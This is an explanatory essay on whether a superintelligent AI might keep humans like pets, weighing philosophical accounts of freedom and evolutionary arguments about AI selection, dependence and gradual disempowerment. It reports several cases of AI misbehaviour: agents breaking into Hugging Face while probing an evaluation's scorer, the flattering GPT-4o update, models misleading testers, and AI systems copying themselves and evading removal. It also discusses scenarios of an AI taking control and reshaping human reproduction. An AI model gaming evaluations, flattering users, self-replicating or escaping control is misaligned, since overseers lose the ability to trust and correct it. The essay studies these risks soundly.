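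An AI could care about all humans and still let their numbers fall. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that gives the last generation of humans a modestly comfortable life but does not let them reproduce, much as a loving owner has a dog neutered. A milder limit of one child per couple would halve the population every generation. Eight billion people would become about eight million in ten generations, or roughly 300 years, without anyone dying early. An AI that cared about what people wanted, as well as their comfort, would have a reason not to impose either limit, since many people want children and grandchildren.

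### How keepers change their pets

People generally want pets they can handle, so they mostly keep animals smaller and weaker than themselves. The Free Press' *you are no longer the smartest type* describes how the writer's pet rabbit accidentally bit him and cut his finger, and points out that he would be dead if the rabbit had been a tiger. A superintelligent AI would have little to fear from human teeth or muscles, but it might well object to people who kept trying to build a rival AI, so the easiest humans to keep would be those who never wanted to build one.

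*Are we the Wolves now?* describes how such a change might happen. An AI could encourage people with preferred traits to have children together, then introduce genetic changes as a way to prevent disease, until it controlled all human reproduction. The essay asks whether this would be bad, since the resulting people might suffer less than we do, and notes that dogs are generally happier in captivity than wolves are. But that comparison is unfair to wolves, because people bred dogs to live in captivity. It would be harder to judge whether well-kept dogs are happier than free wolves.

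Breeding humans for tameness would be slow if it were the only method used. It took 30 or more generations to make most of the Novosibirsk foxes tame, and that many human generations would take about 800 years. Genetic engineering could be much faster, and an AI might be able to use persuasion or drugs to change people who were already alive.

An AI that liked humans might still want to change them, as Soares's comparison with nature lovers who would redesign nature suggests. It might want to remove human aggression or grief, and people might not agree that these are faults.

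People don't always reshape the animals they care about. Birdwatchers generally want wild birds to stay wild, and most cats still look and hunt much like wildcats, because few people controlled their breeding until the last 150 years. Some countries have also begun to restrict breeders. The Netherlands prohibits breeding from dogs with very short muzzles, and in 2023 Norway's Supreme Court upheld a ban on breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels, which are prone to heart disease and to pain from a skull too small for the brain. These limits came after more than a century of breeding for looks, and they depended on vets and campaigners whom breeders could not silence. Unlike dogs, humans under an AI could at least complain for themselves, but their complaints would protect them only if the AI cared about their opinion and had not already altered them to be content.

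## Whether being kept well by a friendly AI would be good

Suppose an AI takes control and never stops caring about people. Everyone has enough to eat, people have the children they want, and the AI rarely prevents anyone from doing anything. Philosophers still disagree about whether this would be good, largely because they disagree about what freedom is.

The answer affects whether anyone should build such an AI. Luck compares building one to boarding a plane. Most people fly despite the risk of a crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were that hijackers released everyone after a few traumatic days, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash.

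### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree however kind the master was. On his definition, which Luck quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- it has the capacity to interfere
- on an arbitrary basis
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

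Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. Power is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no control over its use, even if it is neither cruel nor unreasonable. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speech, religion and where to live. A basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at once, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes doesn't count.

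In *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, Pettit argues that Nora, the heroine of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), is unfree even though her husband adores her and lets her do as she pleases. The law lets him decide whether she may leave the house, whom she may meet and which church she may attend. Pettit compares her to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can pull the reins at any time. On this view, Nora is unfree even if her husband would rather not have this power.

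Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without the other's power giving them reason for fear or deference. They don't need to be equally rich to pass. Someone who has reason for fear or deference fails the test even if they don't feel afraid. Pettit (2026) points out in *Domination and Subordination* that people can be dominated without knowing it, so on this view an AI could dominate people who had never heard of it.

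### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's account to AI. His argument, slightly rearranged from Luck's summary, is:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If people should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would be able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
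4. Anything with that ability dominates them.

Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Premise 3 needs the most defence, because a friendly AI might interfere only when it served people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI might also consult people before acting, as a good government does. But citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, and Sparrow doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. He also thinks they could not look it in the eye as equals, and so would effectively be its pets.

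He accepts that people would remain free if the AI were unable, and not just unwilling, to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could build such an AI. He also questions whether something with hardwired limits on what it can want would be an agent, and therefore whether it would be truly intelligent.

Sparrow's argument leaves out the domination that people already live under. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) distinguishes private domination, by other people or companies, from public domination, by the state. A benevolent despot could protect people from each other while dominating all of them. An AI might similarly protect a worker whose boss can fire her for her opinions, or a wife in Nora's position, but they would then have one master instead of several. For someone who already lives under a dictator, the AI might not add much domination. But workers can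 sometimes change jobs and dictators eventually die, whereas a superintelligent AI might rule everyone permanently.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies that Sparrow's premises also imply that people should not want God to exist. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose perfect goodness follows from its knowledge and freedom. This God could intervene in the world but might never do so. Anyone who would like such a God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, must reject at least one of Sparrow's premises or find a relevant difference between God and the AI.

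Luck looks for this difference in each of Sparrow's reasons:

- **Benevolence.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but people would not control the interference. Pettit counts even well-meant paternalism as domination, because the helper acts on their own view of what is good for someone else.
- **Consultation.** God might consider people's wishes before, say, flooding the world. But people could not remove God from power.
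- **Limits on desire.** A perfectly good God cannot want to do wrong, yet believers still regard God as an agent. Most people are also incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and this does not stop them from being agents.
- **Equality.** Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

He finds no difference between the AI and God that would make only the AI a dominator. The point about limits on desire also directly weakens Sparrow's argument, because it suggests that an AI could be intelligent and still be unable to want to harm people, although it does not show that anyone could build such an AI.

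The comparison has no force for people who do not want God to exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God and does not want the universe to be like that. Someone who would be glad to discover a good God could also consistently object to a company's attempt to build a substitute, because God is good by definition, while an AI's goodness would depend on whether its developers had succeeded.

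### Whether people should want complete freedom

Luck's solution is to reject premise 1, at least if it means that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which AI-made technology corrupts humanity. In both, people decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilization that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, although the AI in it dominates humanity.

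Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something else can still stop them when that is right. An AI should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, for example, but it should not step in whenever a parent scolds a child a little too harshly. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children because removing it would sacrifice adequate care and intimacy, though he acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. He is confident that the loss of freedom would not in itself make a friendly AI bad, but not that such an AI would be the right kind of dominator.

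Luck's alien example doesn't show that people should give up freedom in Pettit's sense. Pettit's basic liberties exclude choices that harm others, so people could be free without being able to wipe out their neighbours. The example therefore justifies only a guardian that could prevent such attacks and do little else. But a superintelligent AI powerful enough to stop all of humanity from going to war could probably stop people from doing almost anything.

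Parents' power is limited in ways that an AI's might not be. Courts can take children away from abusive parents, and children grow up. A friendly AI could try to copy these limits by dividing its power among several independent AIs or by giving people a working off switch. But if it could take the switch back, people would still depend on its goodwill. To end that dependence, it would have to give up some of its power irreversibly, and it might then be unable to protect people from another AI.

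### What rival measures imply for a contented dog

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares his account of freedom with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. The table applies all three accounts, along with welfare, to a contented dog and to a human whom an AI keeps equally well. Pettit is writing about people, so including the dog stretches his account.

| Measure | What it requires | The contented dog | The well-kept human |
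|---|---|---|---|
| Non-frustration (Hobbes) | Nothing prevents them from doing what they want | Free, if it wants only what it can have | Free, if equally content |
| Non-interference (Berlin) | Nobody interferes with any option, even an unwanted one | Free in the park, unfree on the lead | Free while the AI leaves them alone |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | Nobody is able to interfere at will | Unfree | Unfree |
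| Welfare | Life goes well for them | Well off | Well off |

Berlin objects that, on Hobbes's view, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. He therefore compares freedom to having open doors, including doors one doesn't want to go through. Pettit replies that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will.

*Freedom and Actual Interference* defends the view that only actual interference reduces freedom. A law interferes with some actions but can protect people from greater interference. On this view, an AI that restrained one attacker to protect ten victims could increase freedom overall, even if no one could restrain the AI.

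The philosopher Ian Carter argues that the measures agree more often than they seem to, because unchecked power makes interference more likely. How much this matters depends on how stable the AI's kindness is. If the chance that it turns against people is p each year, the chance that it stays kind for n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ceasing to be kind, it has about a 90 percent chance of staying kind for a century, but only about a 37 percent chance of staying kind for a thousand years. Even people who care only about welfare or actual interference would therefore want checks on an AI unless its kindness were almost perfectly stable.

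In the best case, p is zero, and the measures give opposite results. One of Pettit's reasons for valuing non-domination also becomes much weaker. He points out that people under another's power have to keep considering whether their plans will displease the powerful, but people who rightly trusted the AI would not need to. The remaining complaint is that they are its inferiors, even if they never suffer for it.

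Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses in his 2026 paper, thinks that this kind of inferiority matters more than domination. On his account, someone with less power is a subordinate only if the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or the weaker one submits to it. People might therefore avoid the problem if the AI took no satisfaction in ruling and they never flattered it. But Kolodny is describing relations between individual human beings, and it is unclear whether his account extends to an AI.

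Being owned may also harm a human in a way that it does not harm a dog. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, because they cannot form and revise plans for their lives. If he is right, a dog loses nothing by having an owner, as long as it lives well. Most humans can form such plans, so a human pet could be as comfortable as the dog and still lose something important, even if the owner never interfered.

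### Contentment produced by breeding

An AI could remove this difference by breeding humans who did not want to run their own lives. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) considers a similar case with the roles reversed, in which humans create AIs with moral status that want only to serve people, and examines whether this would wrong the AIs. Bales makes the case as favourable as he can by supposing that the AIs enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. Nobody has brainwashed them, because they wanted to serve from the start.

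Bales argues that creating such AIs would still impair their autonomy, or self-government, partly because all their desires derive from someone else's. Such an AI wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Another reason is that the makers chose the AI's desires to suit themselves.

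The objection about derived desires does not apply to all pets. People bred labradors to retrieve, but labradors also want many things that have nothing to do with people, and they often want to fetch for longer than their owners want to throw. Bales therefore doesn't think breeding them impairs their autonomy. He adds that a labrador probably needs less to be autonomous than a being as sophisticated as a human does. Humans bred as companions might similarly have friendships and hobbies of their own. The objection would apply fully only if the AI bred them to want nothing except to please it.

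The origin of their desires is a more general problem. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not. The dean hypnotizes Beth until her mind resembles Ann's in the relevant ways. The two women now want the same things, but only Ann seems autonomous. An AI that used drugs or manipulation to make living adults content would be doing what the dean did to Beth.

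People who were content from birth would have no earlier desires to overwrite, so Mele's test for them is whether they could ever shed the desires they were created with. Ordinary humans may be unable to stop wanting food and warmth, but Bales thinks they are still autonomous because they can change many of their other desires. By this test, breeding people to be slightly more cheerful would do little damage to their autonomy, but making them unable to want to leave would do a lot.

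Bales himself puts more weight on whether the creator respects the being it creates. He suspects that a creator can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if the creator has the being's flourishing in mind and leaves the being free to decide how to pursue that flourishing. An AI that reduced human anxiety for people's own sake might meet this standard, but one that did so because calm people are easier to keep would not, even if the resulting people were the same.

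The nonidentity problem gives the AI a possible defence, since these people would not otherwise exist. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, he wrongs her even if she ends up no worse off.

These arguments assume that a person's autonomy depends partly on their history and their relations with others. Someone who looks only at people's present state of mind will see no difference between Ann and Beth. But that view also implies that a jailer who bred prisoners to love prison would not have affected their autonomy, which is hard to accept. The contentment of people bred to be content is good evidence about their welfare, but it does not show that the arrangement respects them.

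### Ending dependence or sharing citizenship

Philosophers of animal rights disagree about what people owe to animals they have made dependent. The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks people should stop keeping pets altogether. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton write that if only two dogs were left, they would not let the dogs breed, even if every puppy were certain of a loving home. They object that pets are legally property and depend on their owners for everything, including when they eat and go outside. They have rescued dogs themselves and think people should care for the animals already alive.

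Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree in *Zoopolis* (2011) that animals should not be property, but they reject extinction as a remedy because preventing all domesticated animals from breeding would be another way of controlling them. They also do not think dependence is degrading in itself, since every human depends on others in infancy and many do again in old age. They propose making domesticated animals co-citizens, with a right to live in the community and to have their interests count when the community makes rules. People who know an animal well would interpret its preferences, much as carers help some people with severe cognitive disabilities take part in society.

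If an AI applied Francione's remedy to humans by preventing them from having children, they would become the last generation that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. But unless the AI had bred the ability out of them, most humans could live without a keeper, so releasing them would end their dependence without ending the species. Francione's argument is more convincing as a reason not to create dependent humans.

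Co-citizenship fits humans better, partly because they can speak for themselves. *Zoopolis* offers two other models. Wild animals would have something like sovereignty over their territory, while rats and pigeons would be "denizens", with a secure right to stay but fewer benefits and duties than citizens. An AI that cared about people could give them any of these positions, and all three would be better than being property. But people would be free in Pettit's sense only if the AI could not withdraw their status at will. The dogs in *Zoopolis* would have the same problem, because their citizenship would last only as long as humans upheld it.

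## Who is domesticating whom: AI bred by humans, humans dependent on AI

Humans currently relate to AI systems roughly as breeders do to dogs. Developers decide which systems to build, copy and discard, and the ones that spread are mostly those that people find useful. On this view, comparing humans under AI with dogs under humans gets the relation backwards. The novelist Samuel Butler expected the roles to reverse, predicting in 1863 that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

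### Why breeding might keep AI docile

The philosopher Maarten Boudry sees no sign of such a reversal. His Human Progress essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. People at OpenAI decided what to develop and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. Companies retrain chatbots that behave badly, much as dog owners usually put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them. Most customers want a helpful, inoffensive system, so Boudry thinks selection favours the opposite of selfishness.

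Boudry also thinks AI could become tamer than any animal. Cattle still struggle at slaughter because thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct they inherited from wild ancestors. An AI has no wild ancestors, so developers could aim for one that never resists being switched off. But language models can imitate the fear of death and the lying found in human writing. Boudry regards this as storytelling, not evidence of real motives. He may be right, but a model that acts out a story while operating software can still do damage.

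Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, compares robots with animals in her book *The New Breed* (2021). According to The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, she argues that existing laws and customs for pets and work animals can guide how people treat AIs and robots. If a dog bites a visitor, for example, a court can make the owner pay without deciding whether the dog is morally to blame. This works well for machines that people own and can restrain, but less well when the owner cannot restrain the system.

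Even full control over breeding does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

### Why competition might make AI self-serving

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that developers have less control than breeders. Natural selection needs only three conditions, and AI systems meet all of them: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this.

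Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. An AI can also spread by merely appearing useful. Hendrycks expects that people will check their AIs less as months pass without a visible mistake, and that companies that insist on checking will lose business.

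Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and often produces meekness. They think selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. With AI, customers and developers choose, even in a ruthless market. Engineers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems, whereas natural selection mostly accumulates small changes within a line of descent.

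Much of this disagreement depends on how often people catch bad behaviour. Suppose 1 percent of AI systems have a self-serving trait, and that in each round of development people copy these systems 10 percent more often than the rest. If developers detect and discard a share d of them each round, the ratio of self-serving systems to others changes by this factor:

1.1 × (1 − d)

If developers catch no self-serving systems, those systems become the majority after 49 rounds. If developers catch 20 percent each round, the factor is 0.88 and the trait dies out. The break-even catch rate is about 9 percent. Competition can raise that rate by making the trait more profitable, and deception makes the rate harder to reach.

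Boudry and Friederich object that this use of deception is circular, because an AI has a reason to hide selfish motives only if it already has them. But a system can learn to mislead its testers just because training rewards high scores. One reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* challenges him with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows that AI systems can cause serious harm without any history of natural selection, though not that these agents wanted to survive or dominate anyone.

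### How AI training differs from dog breeding

In a 2026 exchange with Boudry, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) warns that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a company may run millions of copies of the same AI, so a single flaw could harm far more people than a bad dog can. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

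Developers do have tools that dog breeders lack. They can run the same system thousands of times from the same starting point and read every number inside it, though they understand only part of what those numbers do. They can also withdraw a bad version quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and started to withdraw it within days. The company later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had performed well in tests, and that training on users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Breeders make a similar mistake when they select pugs for looks that owners like, but undoing that mistake takes generations.

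Evolution can also run much faster in software. Dogs have existed for at least 15,800 years, or more than 5,000 generations at three years each. Hendrycks thinks AI could eventually go through several generations in a few minutes. At one generation a minute, 5,000 would take three and a half days. Major models currently take months to develop, which leaves people time to examine each one.

The most important difference is that dogs never became cleverer than their breeders. Müller and colleagues argue, in the original paper that Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that breeders mostly select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people control it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without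 becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone does not create a desire for power. But a chess program only chooses moves, so we can learn little from it about whether people could control an AI that had access to bank accounts and servers and pursued the wrong goal.

### If AI goes feral

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this the "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to the "breeder" scenario, in which humans control reproduction. They want that control to be centralized and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control would be difficult with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

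Boudry thinks having many AI developers is closer to ordinary dog breeding, in which thousands of owners selected for different traits. He argues that this variety makes AIs less likely to all become selfish. However, a single type could cause serious trouble if it spread on its own.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Domestication can partly reverse, as it did in escaped farm mink within about 50 generations. An AI that copied itself with variations every day would go through 50 generations in under two months, though nobody knows whether its docility would fade at a similar rate.

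Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones that best evade removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes that humans did wipe out several large animals, but says those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas domesticated AIs would hunt the feral ones for people. People would then rely on those AIs for their safety, as shepherds rely on dogs to keep wolves away.

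### Dependence and loss of skill

The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that AI is more likely to domesticate humans than to exterminate them. An AI that still needed people to pay for its servers and repair its cables would do better to reward human allies than to start a war. People would come to rely on it for work, credit and transport. Eventually so many people would benefit that governments couldn't shut it down, just as they can't easily remove motorways that cut through cities. Law-abiding people would ride in robotaxis, while felons and dissidents might end up on no-ride lists.

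"Domestication" is a metaphor here, because the essay describes dependence and control but not managed human breeding. Dependence alone is not enough, since people depend on electricity but are not considered domesticated by it.

One test of dependence is to take AI away and see how well people manage, like leaving the wheat at Rothamsted unharvested. Usage figures don't measure this kind of dependence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, but many of them could presumably stop without much trouble.

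There is some evidence of emotional dependence on chatbots. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

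The evidence for loss of skill is stronger, and comes from several kinds of work:

| Study | People | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (2025) | Doctors at four Polish clinics | Found precancerous growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies after AI arrived, compared with 28.4% before |
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | Nearly 1,000 Turkish school students | Scored 17% lower in maths after practising with a chatbot than students who had practised without one |
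| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 programmers learning a new software library | Averaged 50% on a quiz after learning with AI, compared with 67% for those who learned without it |

Only the Polish study suggests that people lost a skill they already had. It was not a randomized experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The other two were experiments, but they measured how well people learned something new over short periods. The effect also depended on how the AI was designed and used. Bastani and colleagues found that a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code.

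People have given up many skills, such as shoeing horses, without regretting it. Losing a skill is more dangerous when people need it to check or replace the system they rely on, as a doctor does when the software fails.

### Loss of bargaining power

People can keep their skills and still lose influence if nobody needs them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, the indirect influence would disappear and the deliberate kind would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

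This could happen even as people get richer. Suppose people receive 60 percent of all income, and their income grows by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, they are about 80 percent richer, but their share of income has fallen to about 6 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

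Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce each other, even if people notice and resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Firms and countries that hold back may lose to those that don't. Making each AI obey its owner would not solve this, because the owners would still face the same competition.

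Oil states offer a partial test, since they can also raise money without taxing many workers. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, oil wealth has helped authoritarian governments stay in power. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. These cases make the mechanism plausible but not inevitable. The test is only partial because oil states still need soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

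*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AI still depended on people for important work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a forecast about more capable AI, and no one has measured it.

### Genetic change and merging with AI

The narrow definition of domestication would also require humans to change genetically while an AI managed their breeding. Any such change is pure conjecture, as chatbots have been in wide use for less than four years, far less than one human generation.

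AI could affect human evolution without managing anyone's breeding, by influencing who has children and with whom. According to SciTechDaily, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks concludes in his essay *Smaller brains?* (2024) that the genetic effects will probably be small compared with the effects on people's lives and culture. He also warns that such evolution is very hard to predict.

The breeder's equation suggests why the genetic effects might be small. Suppose AI companions make less sociable people a little less likely to have children, so that parents are on average 0.05 standard deviations more sociable than the population. If the heritability of sociability is 0.4, average sociability rises by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, or nearly 300 years, it has risen by only 0.2 standard deviations.

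Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider a more radical change, in which humans and AI become so interdependent that natural selection acts on them as a unit. They compare this with the origin of complex cells roughly two billion years ago, when one microbe took in another. The absorbed microbe's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy.

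*When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that such a merger would require combinations of humans and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. They hardly do so at present, because millions of unrelated people use the same few models and children don't inherit a distinctive AI from their parents. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that even a combination that evolved as one individual would not necessarily think as one.

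If humans and AI did merge, humans might be in the position of the mitochondria rather than the host cell. Mitochondria have lasted for about two billion years and live in almost every cell of the human body. But they can no longer live outside a cell, and human mitochondria keep only 37 genes of their own.
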